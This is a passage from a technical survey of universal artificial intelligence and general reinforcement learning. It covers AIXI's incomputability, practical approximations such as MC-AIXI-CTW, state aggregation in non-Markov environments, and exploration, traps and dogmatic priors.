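General discounting gives the reward at step k a fixed weight γ_k, where the weights have a finite sum. Since each weight belongs to a date, the ratios never change and plans stay consistent. After t steps, let Γ_t be the total weight of all later rewards. The effective horizon for a tolerance ε is the smallest H for which

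Γ_{t+H} / Γ_t ≤ ε.

Everything beyond H steps can then change the value by at most ε. Under geometric discounting the ratio is γ^H, so H is the same at every age. Power discounting uses weights that fall as a power of k. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends power discounting because it is consistent and its effective horizon grows. For example, with γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at age t lies within about the next t steps, so the agent's effective horizon is roughly equal to its age.

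In the example with A and B, an agent with geometric discounting tries B only if γ is above 7/9. A more patient agent explores more, but its planning tree is larger. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the horizon is 459 steps, and the tree has about 10^276 leaves even with only two actions and two percepts.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

A computer with enough time could search any finite tree if it could evaluate ξ, but ξ is only limit-computable. Finding the best action can be even less computable, and Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out by how much in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

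AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. To prove this, suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. We could use that program to build an environment μ that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This μ is computable, so AIXI assigns it a positive weight w(μ). As AIXI follows its policy in μ, its predictions about the results of its actions converge to the truth, so the value it expects from continuing tends to 0. But the expected value of deviating is always at least w(μ), because μ fits the whole history. At some point AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

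The remaining question is whether a program could at least approach AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary computer could approach it through an endless series of improving guesses, since otherwise it could not guide practical work. They place the agents on a scale from logic whose first level, Δ1, contains everything computable and whose second, Δ2, contains everything limit-computable. An ordinary computer cannot reach what lies above Δ2, even through such guesses.

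| Agent, with discounted rewards | Highest level needed for the best policy | For a policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI as Hutter first defined it | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| AIXI with the recursive definition of value | Δ3 | Δ2 |

Ties are one source of difficulty. Increasingly accurate approximations eventually reveal which of two actions has the higher value, but if the values are equal, approximations alone can never confirm it. Either action would then be equally good, yet the definition of an exactly optimal policy still requires the agent to recognise the tie. A policy that only has to come within ε of the best value avoids this problem, because the agent can stop comparing once its estimates are accurate enough.

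The second source is the original definition of value over an infinite horizon, which counts only rewards in futures that never end, though environments in AIXI's class may stop producing percepts. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives a tiny reward once and then 0 forever. Under the original definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. The definition also makes value hard to approximate, because looking further ahead can show that the environment ends, and rewards already counted must then be removed.

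The recursive definition is the Bellman equation over histories, applied to semimeasures. It includes every reward the agent receives, so looking further ahead can only add to the sum. Under this definition, a policy within ε of the best is limit-computable, and ε can shrink to zero over time.

The result that AIXI is not limit-computable therefore applies to the original definition. The proof also uses specially constructed universal machines, and for an arbitrary universal machine Leike and Hutter prove only that AIXI is not computable. Their companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), describes a limit-computable agent that also explores enough to satisfy a weak form of asymptotic optimality. Agents that reason about one another can be limit-computable too, as a later section explains. But limit-computability has little practical value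 on its own, because the program gives no signal when its current choice is good enough to act on.

### AIXItl, a version with fixed limits

Hutter's own answer to incomputability was AIXItl, which limits programs to l bits and t units of computing time per step. It considers programs that output an action together with an estimate of the reward they will achieve. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs whose estimates it can prove are never too high. At each step it runs each of these programs for time t and takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program that printed an enormous number would always determine the action.

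Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits. The proof compares agents by their estimates of future reward, so it excludes a program that acts well if no short enough proof supports its estimate. The computing time per step is of order t · 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. AIXItl is therefore computable, but no one could run it except with tiny limits.

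### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced the first approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. The agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's structure but replaces its two computationally demanding parts. It uses context-tree weighting (CTW) instead of the universal mixture, and Monte Carlo tree search instead of the full expectimax tree.

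CTW predicts one bit at a time, so the agent encodes its actions and percepts as strings of bits. Each candidate model is a small decision tree that chooses a leaf based on the most recent bits. For example, a tree might use one leaf whenever the last bit was 1, and choose between two others based on the bit before it whenever the last bit was 0. Each leaf estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of zeros and ones seen so far at that leaf.

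The prior weight of a tree is 2 to the power of minus the length of a code for its shape, so simpler trees get more weight, as in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5, and the number roughly squares with each further level. CTW nevertheless computes the exact mixture over all of them. It stores one large tree with counts at every node, and combines the nodes from the bottom up:

P(n) = ½ · P_stop(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1).

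P_stop(n) is the probability of the bits seen in context n if the model looks no further back, and n0 and n1 are the two longer contexts. At the maximum depth, P(n) is P_stop(n). A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root, so the work per bit grows with the depth of the tree and does not depend on the number of models.

With depth 1 there are only two models, and they start at even odds. The first uses no context, and the second uses the previous bit as context. Suppose the first bit is 0 and the next four are 1, 0, 1, 0. The first model gives these four bits a probability of about 0.023 and the second gives them about 0.141, so the odds become 6 to 1 in favor of the second. The mixture then predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.79.

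Veness and colleagues adapted CTW to agents by adding action bits to the context without updating any counts for them, and by giving each bit of the percept its own tree.

Their planner, ρUCT, samples the expectimax tree instead of building all of it. It repeats four phases until its time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current history, the planner moves down the part of the tree it has already built. At each choice it takes the action with the highest average return so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of C · √(log T(h) / T(h a)), where T counts visits and C is a constant. The bonus favours actions that it has rarely tried. After each action, the CTW model supplies a random percept.
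2. **Expansion.** When the planner reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. **Simulation.** It continues with random actions until it reaches the horizon.
4. **Backup.** It includes the total reward in the average at every node it passed through.

During each simulation, the model learns from the simulated percepts, as expectimax requires, and the agent then undoes those updates. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for the model. The planner spends little time on unlikely percepts because it rarely samples them.

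### What MC-AIXI-CTW could do

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine small domains without telling it the rules. Running on a workstation of the time, it came close to the best possible score in eight of them. The scores below are average rewards per step over 5,000 steps, after a learning phase. Rewards in these tests could fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Score |
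|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four identical-looking cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Maze in which a mouse sees only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger: listen at two doors, then open one | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger: listen seated, open standing | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid without useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
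| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every domain where the team could run them. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain because there was no reference implementation, so the team had to write its own.

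The results are better evidence about learning than about planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner, which averages random continuations after each possible first action, the scores barely changed in most domains. The exception was extended tiger, where the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that domain the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order, and random continuations seldom contain that sequence.

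The ninth domain was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the agent sees only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight and hints of food. The game has about 10^60 underlying states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

MC-AIXI-CTW also lacked the long horizon that makes AIXI explore. It planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, because longer horizons took too much computation. In the example with A and B, an agent that looks 12 steps ahead tries B only if it assigns the good case a probability above 1/9. The team therefore made the agent act at random most of the time at first, and less often as it learned. This worked in their domains, where mistakes were never permanent.

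The other main limit was the class of models. A tree of fixed depth cannot keep track of a position through an arbitrarily long wait, as the five-room corridor in the first section requires, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with images or sound. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) bases predictions on logical statements about the whole history instead of the most recent bits, and uses an algorithm to select the useful statements. The paper tests this agent on controlling an epidemic in a network of contacts. It calls the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far, but says that finding a good practical approximation is still an open problem.

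Other researchers have tried to remove the search. Veness and colleagues had already found that simulations worked better with actions drawn from a CTW model, trained to predict the planner's own choices, than with random actions. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions and, according to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), approximates AIXI's policy without exhaustive search. Kim and Lee's agent predicts returns directly, without a model of the environment. A later section covers both agents.

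### Networks trained to imitate universal prediction

Neural networks can be trained to approximate a much larger mixture than CTW can. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict each next symbol of the output. The method relies on the fact that when a network is trained to minimise logarithmic loss on sequences from many sources, its ideal predictions are those of the Bayesian mixture, with each source weighted by how often it appears in training. If the sources are programs whose bits are chosen by coin flips, that mixture is Solomonoff's.

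In practice they had to limit each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They also prove that programs of the same length need not be equally likely, since under mild conditions any other sampling rule still gives a universal prior, for a different universal machine. This let them favour programs with interesting output, which became 137 times as common.

The strongest result comes from sources for which CTW is the optimal predictor. On these, the largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, made almost exactly the same predictions as CTW, so it had learned to behave like a Bayesian mixture over trees. On the output of random programs, all the networks beat an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, but this is weaker evidence because Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the bound as loose. Transformers trained on this output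 also became slightly more accurate on 15 unrelated algorithmic tasks, but they failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. LSTMs, an older type of network, did better on the longer sequences.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in their input may roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low prediction loss does not show this, because a predictor can exploit statistical regularities very well without weighting each program q by 2^(−ℓ(q)). The objection is right about tests that measure only loss, but it is weaker against the comparison with CTW, where the network could be checked against the exact mixture.

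A second difficulty is that a small average error can hide large errors in particular environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total logarithmic loss, averaged over the mixture, is at most η bits above the minimum. In an environment μ, its total squared error is at most about

1.1 · (log₂(1/w(μ)) + η / w(μ)).

The first term is the usual error made while learning. The second can be enormous, because with the universal prior it grows like η · 2^(K(μ)). Li and Teng show that such errors can occur. Suppose a string begins one deterministic environment and has probability 2^(−20) under the mixture, and we replace the next 10,485 predictions after it with coin flips. Averaged over the mixture, this adds at most 0.01 bits of error, but in that one environment the predictor guesses blindly for all 10,485 steps. If the environments are drawn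 from the same mixture as in training, the average extra error is only of order η. This helps explain how a model can do well on benchmarks and badly in rare cases.

For the full universal mixture, no computable predictor can keep η finite over an infinite future. For any such predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which it keeps making errors forever, but a finite η would keep its total error finite. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that Sterkenburg reached a similar conclusion in 2018, that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. The bound is therefore useful for sequences of limited length or for restricted classes of programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues could also train only on these.

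These networks only predict. To act as AIXI does, an agent would have to search over actions using a network in place of ξ, and the search could make the network's errors worse. Taking the maximum over many branches tends to select those whose value the network overestimates, and the network is likely to overestimate most in situations that were rare in training. Li and Teng's average-case guarantee does not cover such an agent, because the agent's choices change which situations it meets.

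## Replacing histories with states in non-Markov environments

The approximations of AIXI described so far mostly predict whole percepts and then search over what might follow. An agent can use less computation by sorting histories into a manageable number of states and learning how good each action is in each state. A learner needs to group histories in some way because they never repeat. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) note in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* that most practical algorithms either keep a fixed window of recent steps or compress the history with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at every step. Both methods discard information, and the theory concerns how much an agent can discard before it acts worse.

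### What a state has to preserve

Let φ be a map that assigns every history h to a state s = φ(h) from a finite set. The agent treats all histories in one state alike, so they need to have something in common. There are three versions of this requirement, from strict to loose:

| Type of state | What all histories in one state must share |
|---|---|
| Markov | the probabilities of the next state and reward, for each action |
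| Value-preserving | the optimal action-values Q^∗(h, a), for each action |
| Action-preserving | the optimal action |

Markov states are always value-preserving, and value-preserving states are always action-preserving, but neither statement holds in reverse. Even Markov states need not predict the whole next percept. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) gives the example of a camera image, whose finest details matter for telling an original painting from a copy but not for driving a car.

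### How many observations to keep

In a small example of Hutter's, the observations are fair coin flips, there is only one action, and the reward is r_t = 2·o_{t−1} + o_t, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Hutter requires the current state alone to determine the probability of each reward. If the state is the last observation, the reward may be 0 or 2 after a 0, and 1 or 3 after a 1. If the state is the last two observations, the reward is certain.

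An agent that doesn't know the rule has to discover this from data. Hutter's feature reinforcement learning chooses the map with the lowest cost, where

cost = bits to describe the states, given the actions + bits to describe the rewards, given the states and actions + bits to describe φ.

A run of n symbols of m kinds takes about n·H + ½(m−1)·log₂ n bits. H is the entropy, the average number of bits per symbol at the observed frequencies, and the other term pays for recording the frequencies. Ignoring the bits for φ, the formulas give these costs after 1,000 steps:

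| Observations kept | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Using one observation is slightly worse than using none, because describing the states adds slightly more length than it removes from the description of the rewards. A third observation only adds states to learn about.

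The example depends on Hutter's simplification. If the reward could depend on the previous state as well as the current one, one observation per state would be enough, since two successive states contain both observations. If the reward were delayed by a step, so that r_t = 2·o_{t−2} + o_{t−1}, each state would again need two observations.

Hutter's agent searches for a low-cost map while it acts. It repeatedly splits a state or merges several at random, keeping the change if the cost falls and occasionally even if it rises. It then estimates a Markov decision process by counting transitions, and computes the best policy for that process. To encourage exploration, it adds an imaginary state with a very high reward, which is more likely in the model to follow actions the agent has rarely tried. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) turned the idea into a working algorithm that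 alternates between searching for a map and learning action-values for its states.

### States that are not Markov

The cost criterion favours maps whose states are close to Markov. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proved that this asks for more than good action requires. In one of his examples, there are four observations and the state is only the last digit. With γ = 0.9, the rewards and values are as follows:

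| Observation | Next reward | Next observation | State | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.24 | 01 or 10, at even odds | 0 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0 | 01 | 0 | 0.474 |
| 01 | 0.76 | 00 or 11, at even odds | 1 | 0.526 |
| 11 | 1 | 00 | 1 | 0.526 |

After 00, the next state is 0 half the time, but after 10 it never is, so the states are not Markov. The values still agree because the difference in the next reward exactly offsets the difference in later rewards. Hutter's example has no choice of action, so suppose we add a second action that always gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to 10. Its value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.446 after every observation, so the two states are still enough to determine every optimal action-value and to tell that the original action is better.

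Grouping histories into states that preserve only the optimal action can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose γ = 0, so that only the next reward counts, and there are two observations. Action X gives a reward of 1/6 after observation 0 and 1 after observation 1, and always leads to observation 0. Action Y gives 0 after observation 0 and 1/2 after observation 1, and leads to either observation with equal probability. X is better after both observations, so a single state preserves the optimal action. But if the agent estimates each action from a long run of that action alone, X averages 1/6, because the run stays at observation 0, and Y averages 1/4. An agent using the one-state model therefore chooses Y. Hutter proves that this cannot happen if histories in the same state have exactly the same optimal value, as well as the same optimal action.

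### The aggregation theorem and its bound

When the states are not Markov, the agent can still build a Markov decision process p on them by averaging:

p(s′, r | s, a) = Σ_h B(h | s, a) · μ(s′, r | h a).

Here μ(s′, r | h a) is the true probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r. The weights B(h | s, a) are positive only for histories in state s and add up to 1. Suppose that the optimal action-values of any two histories in the same state differ by at most ε. Hutter's theorem is that the best policy for p, applied in the true environment, then loses at most

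2ε / (1−γ)²

in value after any history. This holds for every environment and every choice of B. If ε = 0, the policy is optimal.

To prove this, let D be the largest gap between an optimal action-value in p and the true one. One step of the Bellman equation shrinks errors in later values by the factor γ, and averaging over merged histories adds at most ε. So D ≤ γD + ε, which gives D ≤ ε/(1−γ). Choosing the best action according to values with this error loses at most 2D at a single step, so the total loss from choosing this way at every step is at most 2D/(1−γ).

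It follows that a finite number of states is enough for any environment. Round each optimal action-value to a grid, and put two histories in the same state if all their rounded values agree. For a permitted loss of δ, and with values between 0 and 1, the number of states is at most

(3 / (δ(1−γ)²))^|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. The bound does not depend on the number of possible observations, the length of the history or how complicated the environment is. It is still large. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, it is 9 million for two actions and about 8 × 10^13 for four.

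*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) removes the exponential dependence on the number of actions. The agent picks one of 1,024 actions, for example, by making ten binary choices. The environment responds only after the tenth choice, and until then the agent receives its last observation again with a reward of zero. With only two options at each choice, the exponent falls from 1,024 to 2, but the planning horizon becomes ten times as long. The resulting bound grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Majeed and Hutter also prove that a nearly optimal policy for the binary version is nearly optimal in the original environment. Majeed's thesis extends the approach to maps that merge actions as well as histories. In a nearly symmetrical grid, for example, such a map can merge mirror-image moves.

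### When Q-learning converges

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps one estimate q(s, a) for each state and action, without a model of the environment. After each step it makes the correction

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [(1−γ) r + γ max_{a′} q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)],

where α is a step size that shrinks over time. The usual proof that the estimates converge to the optimal action-values assumes Markov states. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, replace that assumption with value-preserving states. They also require bounded rewards, step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, and states that remain reachable under every policy.

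In Majeed and Hutter's proof, each history has its own average correction, because different histories in one state can lead to different futures. But all the corrections move the estimates towards the same values, and each reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so their order doesn't matter. They tested the result on the four-observation example, starting from wrong estimates and averaging 40 runs.

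They call the condition necessary as well as sufficient, because a table with one entry per state cannot hold optimal action-values that differ between histories mapped to the same state. The condition is necessary only for convergence to the *optimal* values, and Q-learning can also converge to other values. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves convergence to a limit for ergodic non-Markov processes, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues prove it for Q-learning with a recurrent memory and a table of values. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to act well.

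The requirement that states remain reachable also rules out the heaven-and-hell example. Optimal action-values are lower in hell than at the start, so the two must be different states if the states are to preserve these values. An agent in hell can then never return to the starting state.

### Agents with a limited internal state

In practice, maps from histories to states seldom preserve values exactly. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou analyse an agent that updates its state from the previous state, the action and the new observation. It learns by an optimistic form of Q-learning, in which value estimates start high and receive a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried.

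Their example is a service station where each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step. Slow service is free but finishes at each step with probability 1/2. Customers become scarce if any of the last twelve had to wait, yet the agent's state records only whether a customer is present. Always serving fast earns $0.50 per step, and always serving slowly earns about $0.09. An agent that assumes a fixed arrival rate stays with slow service. An agent that occasionally tries fast service does too, because a single slow service among twelve is enough to keep customers away. Averaged over 200 simulations, the optimistic agent eventually learned to do better.

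The general guarantee uses two quantities. The distortion Δ is the largest difference in optimal action-value between histories in the same state, over all sufficiently long planning horizons. Action-values here are total discounted rewards. The averaging time τ measures how long it takes to estimate the average reward of the best policy that uses only the agent's state. If τ is finite, the agent's long-run loss is at most 4Δ per step compared with the best policy of any kind. In some environments, no policy based on the same states can lose less than Δ. In the same units, Hutter's theorem allows a loss of 2ε/(1−γ) per step, which grows with the planning horizon, so the newer result is much stronger when the horizon is long.

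The guarantee is less useful for predicting how fast an agent learns. Its leading term is

120 · √(S · A · log(2T²)) · T^(4/5)

after T steps, with S states and A actions. Even with two of each, this falls below 0.1 per step only after about 10^22 steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are very weak, and the version of the agent they analyse learned much more slowly at the service station than one with tuned settings. They present the agent as competent to some degree in any environment, but τ is finite only if a policy's average reward is the same from every history. Heaven and hell violate this, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

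### Learning the map while acting

The main objection to the aggregation theorem is that it shows a good map exists without showing how to find one. The map behind the bound is built from the optimal action-values, and an agent that knew those would not need a map. Hutter raises this objection himself and replies that, because of the theorem, a learning algorithm given a rich enough set of candidate maps can search for one that preserves values and ignore whether the states are Markov.

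The search is difficult because examining a map alone may not reveal that it is bad. Even a map with a single state yields a decision process whose Bellman equations have an exact solution, so the agent has to compare maps. If a finer map assigns different values to two groups of histories that a coarser map merges, merging them may lose important information. Hutter shows that such comparisons would identify a smallest exact map if the agent had unlimited data and one of the candidates was exact. In 2014 he listed a version with guarantees for finite data as an open problem.

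Several algorithms solve parts of the problem. *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) chooses the map and the action-values together by minimising the squared Q-learning error plus a complexity penalty. An algorithm by Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2011) selects among candidate maps while acting, and its total loss is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of steps if at least one candidate has Markov states. Hutter argues that this condition could be relaxed, but he only sketches how. The algorithm also maximises average reward, whereas his theorem concerns discounted reward. *Markov Abstractions For PAC Reinforcement Learning In Non-markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Paludo Licks and de Giacomo, 2022) also studies environments whose histories reduce to finitely many Markov states.

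The objection therefore rules out reading the bound on states as a recipe. It has less force against the results on Q-learning and agent states, which describe what a learner achieves with a map chosen in advance, such as one that keeps only the last few frames of a video game. But Dong and colleagues also fix the map in advance, so their analysis does not cover agents such as DeepMind's MuZero, which adapt their maps as they learn.

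A 2026 reply by Kim and Lee describes an agent that predicts its returns from the whole history instead of mapping histories to states, so it does not have to decide in advance which histories to merge. However, the agent's guarantee requires a grain of truth and holds only in the limit, so it gives no estimate of how much experience the agent would need.

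## Traps, exploration and what an agent can be guaranteed to achieve

Most guarantees in general reinforcement learning hold only in the limit, because an agent that may make irreversible mistakes can't be guaranteed much more. In the section on planning, an agent chose between actions A and B, and a failed trial of B wasted a single step. Suppose instead that the failure is permanent. Action A still gives a reward of 0.6 per step. With probability w, action B gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on. Otherwise, the agent gets no more reward, whatever it does next.

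Over m steps, B is worth w·m and A is worth 0.6·m, so the horizon doesn't affect which is better. Waiting doesn't help either. An agent that plays A for k steps and then switches to B expects 0.6k + w(m − k), and w stays the same because playing A gives no information about B. If w is below 0.6, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries B at any horizon. Without the trap, a horizon of 5 was enough to make it try B even when the probability was only 1/4.

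Refusing B is a sensible bet, but it loses 0.4 a step forever if B is good. Trying B loses 0.6 a step if B is bad. A policy that eventually tries B with probability p loses an average of 0.4(1 − p) a step in the good case and 0.6p in the bad one. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 0.4, where both are 0.24 a step. An agent's regret is how much less total reward it gets than it would have by following the best policy for the true environment from the start. Here every policy's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two cases, so a useful definition of success has to set a lower standard.

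### Definitions of success

The gap, V_μ^∗(h) − V_μ^π(h), is how far the value of policy π falls below the optimal value in the true environment μ after history h. Each requirement below refers to a class of environments, any of which might be the true one.

| Notion | What it requires of π |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | the highest value under the agent's own mixture ξ |
| Pareto optimal | no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one |
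| Self-optimising | the gap tends to 0 on every history, including those that other policies produce |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | the gap tends to 0, with probability 1, on the histories that π produces |
| Asymptotically optimal in mean | the expected gap tends to 0 |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | the gap averaged over all steps so far tends to 0, with probability 1 |
| Sublinear regret | the regret per step tends to 0 |

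*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality. Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an agent plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good machine at all other steps. The agent is not strongly optimal, because its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 1 − γ each time it plays the bad machine. It is still weakly optimal, because the fraction of steps it spends on the bad machine tends to zero.

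All three asymptotic notions measure the gap from the history the agent has reached. Oddly, this makes an agent that takes B at once in the trap example strongly asymptotically optimal, because if B was bad, no policy can earn anything afterwards and the gap is zero. An agent that always plays A does not qualify, because its gap stays at 0.4 if B is good. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge the problem and think it is unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments.

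### What AIXI satisfies

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, which means that no policy has a higher average value under ξ. It is therefore also Pareto optimal. Every environment has a positive weight in ξ, so a policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one would have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI's policy is also self-optimising in any class of environments where some policy is. Suppose π is such a policy, and let the agent's mixture cover exactly that class. Since the Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ maximises the weighted average of values after every history,

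Σ_ν w(ν | h) · [V_ν^∗(h) − V_ν^{π_ξ}(h)] ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · [V_ν^∗(h) − V_ν^π(h)].

Each gap on the right tends to 0 by assumption. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that with probability 1 the weights approach limits that add up to 1. A finite number of environments therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and the right-hand side tends to 0. No term on the left is negative, so the term for the true environment, w(μ | h) times AIXI's gap, also tends to 0. With probability 1, w(μ | h) stays above some positive number, so AIXI's gap tends to 0 as well.

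The definition covers every history because the proof needs π to do well on the histories that AIXI produces. No policy is self-optimising even in the class of two environments from the trap example. A long run of A's fits both environments. A policy that then takes B has a large gap if B is bad, and one that stays with A has a large gap if B is good. The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy either, so the theorem gives AIXI no guarantee there.

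*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes if the effective horizon grows without limit. With a long enough horizon, the agent can expect to gain more from a trial than it loses, as in the version of A and B without a trap.

### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

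Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter's summary of the proof, no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets this standard, because in some environments the agent eventually stops exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that needs no trap. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that this change never comes, and a weight of 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With γ = 0.9, a single trial of action 1 at the very beginning raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent explores at first. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing.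 The probability that the change never comes is now 102/103, and another trial is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets from action 0. Since action 0 gives no information about the change, the calculation never comes out differently and the agent never tries action 1 again. If the change comes at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of time.

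### Priors that dictate behaviour

A trap can control an agent that merely believes in it. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives reward 0 forever. They then define a new mixture

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so observations can't change their relative weights, and the normalized weight of ν stays at 1/(1+ε). Deviating has a value of at most ε/(1+ε), because it earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. It is a legitimate universal prior because it still gives every computable environment a positive weight.

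For ε = 0.01, the machine behind the biased prior needs only 7 extra bits to run any program of the old one. Those bits raise the bound on Solomonoff's total squared prediction error by less than 3, which is negligible over a long run, but they can fix an agent's behaviour forever. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would by guessing at random. Only an agent that looks just one step ahead is immune, because it ignores future punishment.

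Two other priors cause similar problems. Under the indifference prior, the machine uses the first m bits of each program as a mask that determines which of the agent's first m actions, each 0 or 1, to flip before it runs the rest of the program. All masks are equally likely, so the first m percepts do not depend on the agent's actions, and every policy is optimal for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The Gödel prior, which Leike describes, stops AIXItl from acting at all.

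The same constructions affect the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses the original machine. For some choices of the measure's machine, an agent that does nothing scores within ε of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter accept that a search for a natural machine should exclude these artificial ones. One way to do this is to require short translations to and from a reference machine, but they point out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. A limit on translation length would also exclude dogmas about complicated policies long before it excluded "do nothing", because describing the dogmatic machine takes about as many extra bits as describing the policy π.

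Pareto optimality doesn't help, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy dominated a given policy π, the two would choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. The other policy does worse there, so it doesn't dominate π. Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

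### Limits on every agent

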